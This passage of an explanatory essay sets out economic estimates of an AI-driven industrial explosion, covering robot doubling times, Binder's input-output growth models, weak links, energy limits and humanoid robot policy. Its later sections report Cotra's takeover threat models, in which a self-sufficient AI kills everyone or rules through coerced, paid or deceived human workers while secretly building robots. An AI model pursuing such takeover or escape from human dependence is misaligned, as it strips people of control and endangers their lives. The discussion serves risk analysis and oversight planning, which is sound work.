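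This calculation leaves out wear. It also counts only the equipment used in manufacturing, although factories depend on mines, power stations and roads that would have to double too.

The other route starts from the payback time of a single robot. A robot that works day and night at the pace of the best workers might do $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months if it costs $100,000. But that price includes only a small charge for factory use, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also do the engineering and management. They trust this route less than the first. It also assumes that each robot does the work of six people, but UBTECH's robots each do less than one person's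 work.

Davidson and Hadshar are not certain of the one-year figure. They call their note rough, and they conclude in its appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". For comparison, the latest doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years.

They also expect growth to speed up, because products get cheaper as makers gain experience. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. At that pace, any number of doublings would fit within six years. The number of robots can't keep doubling without limit, so at some point a physical limit or a human decision has to slow growth.

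### An economy with one product

Binder's method includes the mines, power stations and roads. It is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy with one product that serves as material, fuel and equipment.

Let *Y* be a year's output. Producing it uses up *aY* as materials and energy and requires equipment worth *kY*. A share *d* of the equipment wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, all the remaining output becomes new equipment, and the economy grows at a rate *g*:

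*Y* = *aY* + *dkY* + *gkY*

The three terms on the right are materials, replacements and growth. Dividing by *Y* and rearranging gives:

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

With *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.08, *g* is about 0.55 a year. The doubling time is 0.693/*g*, or about 1.3 years. These rates compound continuously, so a *g* of 0.55 means output grows by about 73% a year.

Robots and their computers count as equipment, so costlier robots raise *k*. Slow construction works differently. If equipment takes *τ* years to come into use, the equipment that starts work today dates from a time when the economy was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gτ*):

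*g* = *e*^(−*gτ*)(1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

*g* appears on both sides of the equation, so solving for it takes trial and error. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 1.3 years |
| Robots and computers add 0.05 to *k* | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| Robots and computers cost ten times as much, adding 0.5 to *k* | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
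| Equipment takes six months to come into use | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| Equipment takes two years to come into use | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| People consume half of the output left after materials | 0.23 | 3 years |
| People consume 80% of it | 0.045 | 15 years |

The last row is close to how rich countries divide their output today. In this example, full automation without more investment gives growth of under 5% a year. Explosive growth also requires the machines' owners to reinvest much more than people do now.

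### Binder's 398 industries

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026, does the same calculation for 398 American industries. It relies on *input-output tables*, which the US government compiles by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. The tables record, for example, how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars. Other official data give the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. The equation keeps its form:

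*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Now *x* is a list of every industry's output, *A* is the table of materials, *D* is the table of replacements and *B* is the table of equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest *g* at which all the industries can grow together, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

In that mix, construction rises from under 5% of output today to nearly 20%, and machinery from about 1% to 17%. Making robots accounts for only 1.4%, so their cost matters less than one might expect.

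Binder then makes the assumptions less favourable one at a time, for three levels of factory use.

| Included in the estimate | Present working hours | Doubling time at present hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.20 |
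| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of the output consumed | 0.23 | 3 years | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The delays are short, averaging six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The last row uses a textbook model of saving, in which people consume roughly half of what could have gone into growth. Binder expects robots to work long hours, so he thinks the true figures lie between the last two columns.

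If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 per year, a doubling time of 2.1 years. Binder treats this as the pessimistic case, but for robots it is close to the present cost. His standard robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, or $7,500 per worker. The $100,000 humanoid that works two shifts at half a person's speed replaces one worker, so it costs 13 times as much for the same labour. The cost of computing is even less certain. Binder bases it on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

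Binder doesn't combine the tenfold costs with the other deductions. If those deductions reduced growth by the same proportions as before, output would grow about 14% a year and double roughly every five years. That is still several times faster than any rich economy grows today.

The result isn't specific to American industry. With free labour and a coarser set of tables, Binder gets rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. The method also has a decent record. Binder writes that its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points, though he was not projecting an economy in which machinery had sixteen times its usual share.

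A more serious weakness is that the tables average many products within each industry. These averages hide parts that only one company can make, such as a mirror for a lithography machine, and the shortage of precision gears. On the other hand, Binder assumes that factories keep the methods of 2017, which suited human workers at human wages. He expects growth to be considerably faster once those methods change.

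### Who would pay for the machines?

Binder's main argument for high investment is competition. If two countries start with equal industry and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice as much industry as the second after two years. Companies face similar pressure. This is a good reason to expect more investment than today, though perhaps not in democracies where voters have just lost their jobs.

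The early build-out also needs funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine and AI income cover the investment that further automation needs. Until then, the build-out depends partly on workers' savings, which automation may be shrinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that high returns would quickly attract outside investors. The number of robots could then grow faster than income from robots alone could fund, at least while robots were a small part of the economy.

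A review by two researchers at Epoch AI offers a different way to check the cost of replacing workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. In one of their models, without any technical progress, growth passes that threshold if replacing a worker costs no more than:

*c* = $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

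Here *s* is the share of output that people save. At a saving rate of 20%, *c* is about $15,000, which is also their estimate for the computing needed to replace one worker. But that pays only for a digital worker. A $100,000 robot that replaced one person would require a saving rate of about 75%, while Binder's $7,500 per worker would require less than 20%. In this model, explosive growth at ordinary saving rates therefore requires robots that are much cheaper or much more productive than today's.

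### Starting from today's economy

The economy can't grow at these rates immediately, because it has far too few machine-tool makers and too many shops and offices. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long the transition would take if full automation became possible at once and nobody's consumption fell.

Machinery and metal production double within months because both start small. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder uses utilities as his measure of overall growth. At present working hours, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. If plants ran day and night, the first doubling would take 2.4 years.

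Those figures leave out construction delays and assume that everything beyond today's consumption goes into growth. With plants running day and night, half of output saved and an average construction delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With 30% saved and a one-year delay, the first takes nearly seven years.

The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Epoch AI's study of robot supply chains, apart from a delay while the first factories open.

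In this model, investors know in advance which industries to expand. Real investors would hesitate, and Binder accepts that this could add time. He also points out that the economy may already have shifted towards automation by then, which would save time.

In a simpler version of the model, the size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. A separate automated sector would match the old economy in about five years if investors put in 13% of national output, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1%. Because the sector's growth compounds, the much smaller investment would delay the explosion by only about seven years.

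### The tasks that resist automation

The argument is harder to defend if automation is only partial. If people must still do 5% of the work, output can grow at most twentyfold. Binder expects AI to automate the remaining tasks before the economy has grown that much. Until then, people freed from other jobs could do them.

But as Timothy B. Lee's example of the Chilean mine showed, those people have to be at the right site. Suppose the mine employs 100 people and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining 1% amounts to one full-time job, but it involves five different trades and can come up at any hour. Covering one trade day and night takes about four people, so the mine needs about 20. The 100 people who used to run one mine can now run about five, rather than the 100 they could run if each mine needed only one person.

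AI could reduce that number by talking one person through the work of all five trades, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. Four people could then run a mine, and the original 100 could run 25. So Lee's point lowers the limit on growth considerably but still allows a lot of growth. In his debate with Cotra, Lee expects companies to expand production with robots doing most of the work and people the rest. His objection counts much more against the idea that AI could do without people altogether.

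*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* breaks down the jobs a self-reproducing economy would need. More than half of the tasks either would be unnecessary without human workers or, like paperwork and planning, don't require a body. Another 14% consist of operating vehicles or reading instruments. The remaining third require movement and dexterity, and about half of that manual work is in factories, where conditions suit robots best.

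Binder guesses that today's hardware could not do "a few percent" of tasks even with excellent AI, especially routing cables and working by touch where nobody can see. People could do these tasks during the build-out, and new equipment could make them unnecessary. His case is strongest for factories. He admits that he has not gone through construction tasks one by one. For repairs, he relies partly on videos of remote-controlled robots doing housework, which are weak evidence of whether a robot's hands would survive a year of pulling cable.

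Economists call a more general version of this objection *weak links*. If production needs every one of many tasks, a shortage of one limits output even when the others are unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and fit it to American data. In the model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, modeled incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

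These analyses conflict less than they seem to, because Binder asks what happens once all the weak links in physical production are gone, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long it takes to remove them. Jones and Tonetti also count the whole economy, including services that an economy of robot factories could do without. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts the fastest growth that Jones considers at 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

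Some weak links might never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a model in which people keep working if even one essential physical task costs too much to automate. That seems possible as a result about wages, but a task that needs few workers can stay with people for a long time without holding up much production.

### Slow adoption and refusal

Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. He says nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years hardly matter. He also expects such AI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like a new kind of machine, because it could learn a job as a person does.

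Experience with physical machines is less encouraging. Lee visited a university campus where small delivery robots from Starship worked well, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later Starship was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. Driverless haul trucks have also spread slowly. Neither product could learn new jobs for itself, so Binder may be right that better AI would spread faster, but machines still need spare parts, repair shops and buyers.

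Governments could also block this growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more credible obstacles, but think that stopping growth this way would probably require lasting global cooperation. Binder agrees and expects some country to accept the robots for profit or military strength. But that country might still need lithography machines, magnets or robots from countries that refuse. An automated economy might eventually arise almost anywhere, but its first factories would depend on the existing supply chain.

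### Energy and the limits of demand

Binder finds that oil is the only natural resource that would run seriously short. Building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use most of the world's oil reserves. Metals are a smaller problem. Copper ore has become much poorer since 1900, but mining is such a small part of the economy that even large cost increases would slow growth only slightly.

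With factories running day and night, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50, while replacing them with solar panels and four hours of battery storage lowers it to 0.45. Four hours of storage can't power a factory through the night, so running around the clock on solar would need more batteries or another source of power.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that energy also limits growth, because a solar-powered factory has to collect the energy to make its successor's panels. If a panel takes a year to produce the energy used to make it, and half of all energy goes into new panels, solar capacity takes at least about 1.4 years to double. This is compatible with the slower estimates but counts against doublings in days or weeks, unless panels can be made with far less energy.

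*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, responds to Erdil and Besiroglu's review and argues that models of explosive growth have their conclusion built into their assumptions. Growth can continue forever if output is proportional to the stock of machines, but it eventually fades if output rises even slightly less than proportionally.

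Returns probably will diminish eventually, as the objection says, but it could take a long time for this to slow growth much. If output rises with the 0.9th power of the stock of machines, instead of in strict proportion, output per machine is still half its original level after the stock has grown a thousandfold. Returns would have to diminish much more steeply to prevent the first few doublings. They might do so if land, energy or some scarce part ran short, so the strength of the objection depends on physical limits that can be estimated.

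The think tank also doubts that anyone would buy so much output. If owners kept spending all their income on more machines, it argues, the result would be something like China's empty housing developments. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, and after that, growth would depend on new wants, military competition or projects that people today can't afford. The calculation of physical output also doesn't address whether people would have the income to buy the goods.

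### Possible or likely?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a note introducing a podcast with Binder, Grilo (2026) writes that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the result of the calculation doesn't depend on when full automation arrives.

Binder largely accepts this. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. But he argues that they then need technological reasons for their forecast, because ordinary economic obstacles such as construction delays and higher metal prices are too small to close the gap. The figures support his argument for the first few doublings.

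In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at "about even", but cautioned against putting much confidence in that figure. AI has advanced enormously since then, which should raise the estimate, though progress in mathematics and software is weaker evidence that AI will be able to do physical work such as repairing a grinding mill.

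Robots would do most of the physical work before they did all of it, and growth during that earlier stage is harder to calculate. It would depend on how many people each site still needed for the remaining tasks, which input-output tables don't record.

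## What would change if AI no longer needed human labour?

As long as people mine the materials for AI hardware and build and repair it, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. If robots took over all that work, AI could outlast people, and governments would have less need for workers and soldiers. Chinese and American policies on humanoids deal with industrial growth, product safety and hacking, but not with AI's dependence on people.

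### Why an AI would have to keep people alive

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls AI systems self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely using the chips, factories, power stations and robots already in place.

Without human labour, AI would have to do more than make repairs. At first, it could fit more copies of itself onto the same chips by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. Later still, it would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

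The definition depends on which machines are in place as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run every power station through robots but people still ran them, AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate their production as soon as AI can handle it, and anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about something important.

She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. Some people fear that an AI with goals that conflict with ours would kill everyone. If it did so before it was self-sufficient, it would also destroy itself.

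Without human workers, electricity would probably fail within days or weeks in most places, because people deliver the fuel and repair the grid. The chips would last longer. If GPUs broke at the rate Meta recorded and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after five years. So an AI might not need to be fully self-sufficient before it stopped relying on people, but it would need enough robots to keep some power stations running while it built everything else it needed. Cotra allows that it might find a creative way to do this.

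The argument also assumes that the AI understands its situation and wants to survive. An AI might not hold back if it overestimated its robots or if its goal did not require it to survive.

### Ruling with human hands

An AI could also hold power without killing anyone. Cotra says it could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. Human dictators likewise rely on other people for physical work.

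An AI that still needed human labour could persuade people that they were better off under its rule, threaten them, or pay them. Many employees have never met the owners of their company and might not notice if an AI took over the management. An AI could use such people to build the robots that would later replace them. Cotra points to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI does this in secret.

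AI's dependence on people therefore protects better against extinction than against losing control. Workers could refuse to cooperate, but only if they realised what was happening and acted together. Cotra concludes that developers should put safety measures in place before AI becomes self-sufficient. She also suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency.

### Cameras and earpieces

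How hard it would be to control the workers AI needs depends on how many there are. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

She also asks about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people would keep AI running alongside millions of robots. The people would do the odd jobs that the robots could not, wearing cameras on their heads and taking instructions from AI through earpieces. None of them would need to be a chip engineer, because the AI would have the knowledge.

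Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it. He thinks it would take far more than a thousand people because the jobs are spread too widely, from mines to telephone poles. He first says tens of millions, but later says he doesn't know whether it is millions or hundreds of millions.

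He adds that if a thousand humanoids were enough, AI could use ones that broke down every week and keep replacing them. At $100,000 each, replacing them would cost about $5 billion a year, which a large AI company could afford. But people would be doing those last jobs because robots could not do them at all, so new robots might not help.

The imaginary mine with 100 workers still needed about 20 people after 99% of the work was automated, because it had to cover five trades day and night. It needed only four if AI could guide one person through the work of all five. As a rough estimate, a supply chain of 25 million people that shrank in the same proportion would need five million people without AI guidance and one million with it. Getting down to thousands would require most sites to run for long periods with nobody there.

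An AI would struggle to control a million people in dozens of countries without anyone noticing. Cotra warns that if it needed only a few thousand, a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers might be enough.

The equipment is cheap, and companies have an ordinary reason to use it, because it would make new workers productive sooner. AI could therefore come to direct much physical work without anyone intending to make AI less dependent on skilled people.

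### Ten years or fifty

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 | Less than a 10% chance by about 2046, median about 2076 |
| Chance that it never happens | Not given | 10% to 20% |
| People needed with AI directing them | Possibly thousands | Probably tens of millions, but unsure |
| Main obstacle for robots | Control | Cost, durability and repair, as well as hands |

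Lee bases his forecast partly on self-driving cars. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI itself becomes much more intelligent.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about what a superintelligent AI could invent. Cotra thinks it might never need millions of robots, because it could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. Progress in robots therefore can't settle the whole disagreement.

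Both name evidence about robots that would change their minds within two or three years. Cotra wants to see how fast robot hands improve and humanoid production grows. She would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics made no progress. She would also conclude that progress was slower if machines in general did not take over more of the AI supply chain.

Lee is watching how many humanoids are built, what they can do, and above all how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in their number as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. He expects specialised machines to spread anyway, so more of them would not change his mind.

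The evidence from 2026 is mixed on these tests. Humanoid shipments roughly tripled, the kind of growth Lee said would change his mind. But most of the robots went to shows, laboratories and classrooms, and humanoid hands still wear out within weeks or months in industrial work.

### When people become a burden

Cotra later divided the path to full automation into smaller steps in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. She asks how much an industry's output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. The answer has always been 100% in every major industry. Even on a modern farm, the machines would stand idle.

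An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something without people, however little. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. The numbers below illustrate these thresholds for an industry that makes 100 servers a day.

| Stage | Servers a day without people | Servers a day without AI |
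|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 95 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 80 |
| Just past parity | 50 | 49 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A person who teams up with a chess program will weaken its play unless they accept every move it suggests.

Cotra applies these steps to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power stations. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data. She thinks that reaching the same milestones in production would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots.

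Lee would dispute the word "mainly", because building enough durable robots is the part he expects to take decades. Better AI researchers could design tougher robot hands, but someone would still have to test them for months and build factories to make them.

*AI production supremacy* goes well beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra argues that making AI hardware takes such varied skills that machines able to do it better without people would also do better without them at almost any physical goal, from launching a rocket to winning a war. Every country would then rely on an automated military, and AI could easily take over if it tried.

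The incentives would also change. An owner of self-sufficient AI could do without people but might still gain by employing them, whereas under production supremacy every person kept on would reduce output. A company or an army could still keep people in charge for safety, but it would fall behind rivals that did not.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

Binder sees a political danger in full automation, even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and fight, and he thinks this need has helped keep rulers accountable. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Where oil revenue funds the government, rulers have less reason to care what the public wants, and many don't.

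The balance of power between countries could shift too. A small country with automated factories could have more firepower than a much larger one without them. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival.

Not all oil states fit Binder's pattern. Norway was an established democracy with courts, parties and a free press when it found oil in 1969, and it is still a democracy. It seems to matter whether these institutions exist before the oil is found. That is encouraging for existing democracies, but not for countries where citizens already have little power.

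Pensioners are another counterexample. Most neither work nor serve in the army, but governments court them because they vote. But votes matter only if officials, police and soldiers respect the result. In August 1991, Soviet commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Robot soldiers would not refuse such an order unless someone had designed them to. This makes automated armies and police a greater threat to democracy than automated factories.

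Citizens could also own part of the new wealth. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. But people would have to win such rights while governments still needed their labour. During the transition, workers whom machines could not yet replace might become very powerful, but they would be a small group, and many might live abroad.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and might win the industrial race even after losing the race to advanced AI. One likely advantage is that they can hold down consumption. In the one-product economy, growth was more than twice as fast when people consumed nothing as when they consumed half the output left after materials. A democracy that shared its wealth generously could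 therefore fall behind, at least for a time.

Binder doesn't think any of this is inevitable. The same machines could build houses and hospitals, and he thinks they could give everyone a wealthy American's standard of living within a decade or so of full automation. He expects the main obstacles to be political.

### What governments are doing about humanoids

China mostly promotes humanoid and general-purpose robots. In January 2025, a Shanghai centre backed by national and local government opened a training site for more than 100 humanoids. In its annual work report that March, the government listed embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body) among the industries it wanted to foster. By 2026, government data centres were among the main buyers of humanoids in IDC's count. China's planned standards cover areas including mechanical safety and privacy, while the August plan for coal mines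 calls for robots to replace people in dangerous jobs.

The United States is more concerned about who makes the robots. Its July 2026 ban on new foreign models applies to mobile robots from every country, not just China, according to FCC (2026). The ban does not cover fixed industrial arms or affect purchases by the federal government. On the same day, the FCC barred new foreign-made power inverters, which are also used in data centres, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here’s why* (2026).

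At least one major chipmaker already relies on foreign-made mobile robots. Intel feared that under the ban its robots would no longer receive equipment updates, which could hinder production, according to *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026). On 22 October the FCC gave the company a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting American chip production, according to *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (Reuters, 2026).

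Other companies can apply for an exemption if they commit to moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. On 20 November the FCC exempted 71 companies that make or import drones, routers, robots or inverters. In return, the companies promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

Congress has considered further limits. In July the House passed a bill to stop the military using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). A House subcommittee also examined the GUARD Act, which would keep Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure. An industry representative told the hearing that China was repeating the strategy that won it the drone market (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over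 security*, 2026).

Any networked fleet of robots could be used for espionage or sabotage. The robots carry cameras through factories and warehouses, and many accept updates or commands remotely. Because they often run the same software, a single security flaw could affect thousands of them at once. The security agencies behind the ban warned that attackers could spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

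Making robots domestically reduces a foreign government's influence over the manufacturer, but an American robot on a badly protected network is still easy to attack. Domestic manufacturing also would not help against an AI already authorised to control the robots. An AI that seized every humanoid in the world today would have tens of thousands of machines, far too few to run a supply chain, and most of them were built for shows and research. The risk would be much greater with millions of capable robots.

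None of these measures limits how much of the AI supply chain robots may run, or requires anyone to count the workers the chain still needs. China's support for robots will tend to reduce the number of workers needed. The American ban may slow that decline at first by restricting the supply of robots, but its exemptions encourage companies to build a domestic robot industry.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, starting with questions such as how automated TSMC's factories are, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. A government could collect much of this by asking companies which jobs still require a person on site and how long production could continue if nobody did those jobs.
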